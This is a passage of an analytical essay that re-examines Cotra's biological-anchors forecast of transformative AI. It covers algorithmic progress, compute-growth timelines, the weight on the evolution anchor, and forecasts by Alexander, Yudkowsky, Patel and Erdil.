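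Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the figure needs to be adjusted for algorithmic progress since then. Six years of threefold annual gains multiply it by 729, to about 7 × 10^28 effective FLOP. If the gains were sixfold a year, the result would be about 5 × 10^30.

Models trained at this scale do a great deal of useful work. According to Alexander, tests by the evaluation group METR showed that by March 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and was close to doing a full day's work. The mathematical discoveries are less certain evidence of what models at this scale can do. Fable helped find the Jacobian counterexample, and Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought it could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even a run ten times larger, with the same threefold yearly gains from algorithms, would fall short of the evolution anchor by a factor of more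 than 10^11.

If these models count as transformative, the lifetime anchor was about right, because its median of 10^28 is close to the 7 × 10^28 that the models used. The other anchors were then too high, the short-horizon one by a factor of more than a hundred and evolution by more than a trillion. If the models don't count as transformative, the lifetime anchor's median was too low and all the others are still possible.

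Cotra's standard was a change as large as the industrial revolution, and people disagree about whether current models could bring one about. Sutskever thinks people learn better than models, and someone who agrees with him can accept everything Anthropic disclosed and still think models lack the most important ability. But the disclosure shows that programming and long technical tasks don't require computation on the scale of evolution, at least for a model that starts from human text.

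Alexander goes further and says that current models rule out the short-horizon anchor, since they can already handle tasks that take seconds and haven't become AGI. He confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's is how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's is how long a model acts in training before it gets useful feedback. A model can get feedback on every token and still learn to do work that takes hours. If anything, the large gains in ability from pretraining are evidence for the short-horizon view.

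Kaplan's figures also show how much reinforcement learning can add to the same prior. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on one base. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better prior, with a loss of about 0.876, but scored only 137. Nobody has published how much computation each improvement took, so the figures don't show which was the better use of it.

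Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Progress sped up in 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed much of the speedup.

### Fifteen orders of magnitude

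The gap between 10^26 and the evolution anchor is 15 orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

Growth of 10.7-fold covers 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and growth of 3.6-fold covers 0.56.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above 10^26 | Years at 10.7-fold | Years at 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after both corrections | 2 | 2 | 4 |
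| Short horizon | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Genome | 7.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Medium horizon | 8.5 | 8 | 15 |
| Long horizon | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Evolution | 15 | 15 | 27 |

Counting the algorithmic gains since 2020 would reduce each figure in the 10.7-fold column by about three years. Replacing the evolution anchor with the short-horizon one moves the forecast 10 years earlier at the faster rate of effective compute growth and 18 years earlier at the slower one, so the choice of anchor changes the forecast less when growth is faster.

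Neither rate can continue for long. Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's GDP (now about $300 billion) on a training run, and that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years. At the prices used for the invented model, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million. If physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the cost will reach Cotra's limit in about seven years. After that, ignoring economic growth, physical computation can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, so reaching the evolution anchor would take about 20 years instead of 15.

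Algorithmic progress might slow too, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how this would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of task length. The model assumes that AI can't keep accelerating research through better software alone, whereas Davidson's model produces its fastest results when AI can do so.

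### Would an AI without human data benefit from the same algorithms?

The evolution anchor matters most if human text turns out not to be enough. But the threefold yearly gain comes from measurements on language models, and it may be much too high for an AI trained without text.

Part of the gain comes from choosing better text and training on other models' answers, which would not help a developer who uses no human data. The rate also depends on the task, as Cotra's reliance on AlexNet showed. Some improvements also depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes advances that already help small language models from those whose benefits appear only as computation increases. Davidson (2026) illustrates the second kind in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models save 10%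 of the computation in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

This may not favour an evolution-sized project, even though it would be the largest run of all, because the computation in Cotra's estimate is spread over 10^21 worm-sized brains. A technique that helps only large networks might do nothing for brains that small, however large the total computation. Better ways of calculating weight updates would help a developer who trained the creatures by gradient descent, but not one who copied natural selection literally.

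The next table gives the years needed to get from 10^26 to 10^41 FLOP, depending on how much of the threefold gain carries over. The last column includes the limit on spending.

| Share of the gain that carries over | Years at constant growth | Years with the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 20 |
| Half, in orders of magnitude | 19 | 33 |
| None | 27 | about 100 |

Real projects would probably fall between these rows. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude by 2100. The rows range from 20 years to a century, so a growth rate measured on language models shouldn't be applied automatically to an AI that learns without people.

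### Moving the evolution anchor's 10%

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. A forecaster convinced that pretraining makes the anchor irrelevant can move that weight elsewhere and see how much the forecast changes.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The evolution anchor, which had 10% of the weight, contributed almost nothing to the first two figures. Even with the improvements in algorithms she expected, it would require about 3 × 10^36 FLOP in 2050, thousands of times more than would be affordable under her assumptions. Redistributing its weight proportionally among the other possibilities therefore raises the probability by 2050 to 47 ÷ 0.9, or about 52%.

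The same calculation works for other starting weights:

| Weight on the evolution anchor | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 52% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 8% | 47% |
| 50% | 4% | 26% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% |

Removing the evolution anchor moves Cotra's median from 2052 to about 2049. Even if its whole 10% weight went to an anchor that developers were certain to reach in time, the median would move only to around 2046. Correcting the growth rates changes the date far more. But the substitution would greatly change the forecast of someone who had thought evolution's computation was probably necessary.

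The weight doesn't have to move towards earlier dates. If Byrnes is right that evolution's main product was a learning algorithm, a forecaster might move the 10% to the possibility that researchers still have to discover something comparable. That could happen next year or in 30 years, and extrapolating computation wouldn't help much to predict when.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole approach was mistaken. As Alexander summarises the objection, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant. By analogy, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and that change was not a steady gain in efficiency. Yudkowsky also thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then.

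Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050, but that no new paradigm had arrived by March 2026. Performance had mostly kept improving predictably with computation. The closest thing to a new paradigm came in 2024, with models that use more computation to reason before they answer, but Alexander considers this change too small to count.

The substitution gives Yudkowsky's objection some support, because an estimate of how much worms computed over 600 million years doesn't account for the possibility that a developer could start from human writing instead. But Cotra's framework did allow for this in its short-horizon anchor, and the researchers who told her that predicting text might supply most of the training have so far been largely right.

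Critics can fairly complain that a model which gives 2030 or 2053 depending on a few inputs can't be a strong reason to believe either date. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn similarly argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates instead of a range. The model gave a probability below 10% to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Still, because Cotra wrote down her inputs, critics could find the one that had gone wrong, which they couldn't have done if she had published only a prediction.

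### Sample efficiency and current forecasts

Alexander puts the current range of forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Two forecasts from November 2026 show how wide the disagreement still is. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

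Neither forecast requires anyone to repeat evolution. Much of the difference between early and late dates can depend on sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. Patel changed his mind largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, where a model can make millions of attempts and a program can check them. Poor sample efficiency there mostly means that more computation is needed. Much of AI research is similar, since a developer can run many experiments and measure the results. If AI comes to match the best AI researchers, it might find the more efficient learning algorithm that Sutskever thinks people have.

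Such a discovery would matter less for mathematics than for the work of Patel's video editors, because nobody can give a model a million attempts at that job. If sample efficiency improves slowly, AI could surpass mathematicians years before it could replace those editors, and a date like 2040 for full automation would be reasonable. If it improves quickly, AI could automate most of the remaining work soon after mathematics.
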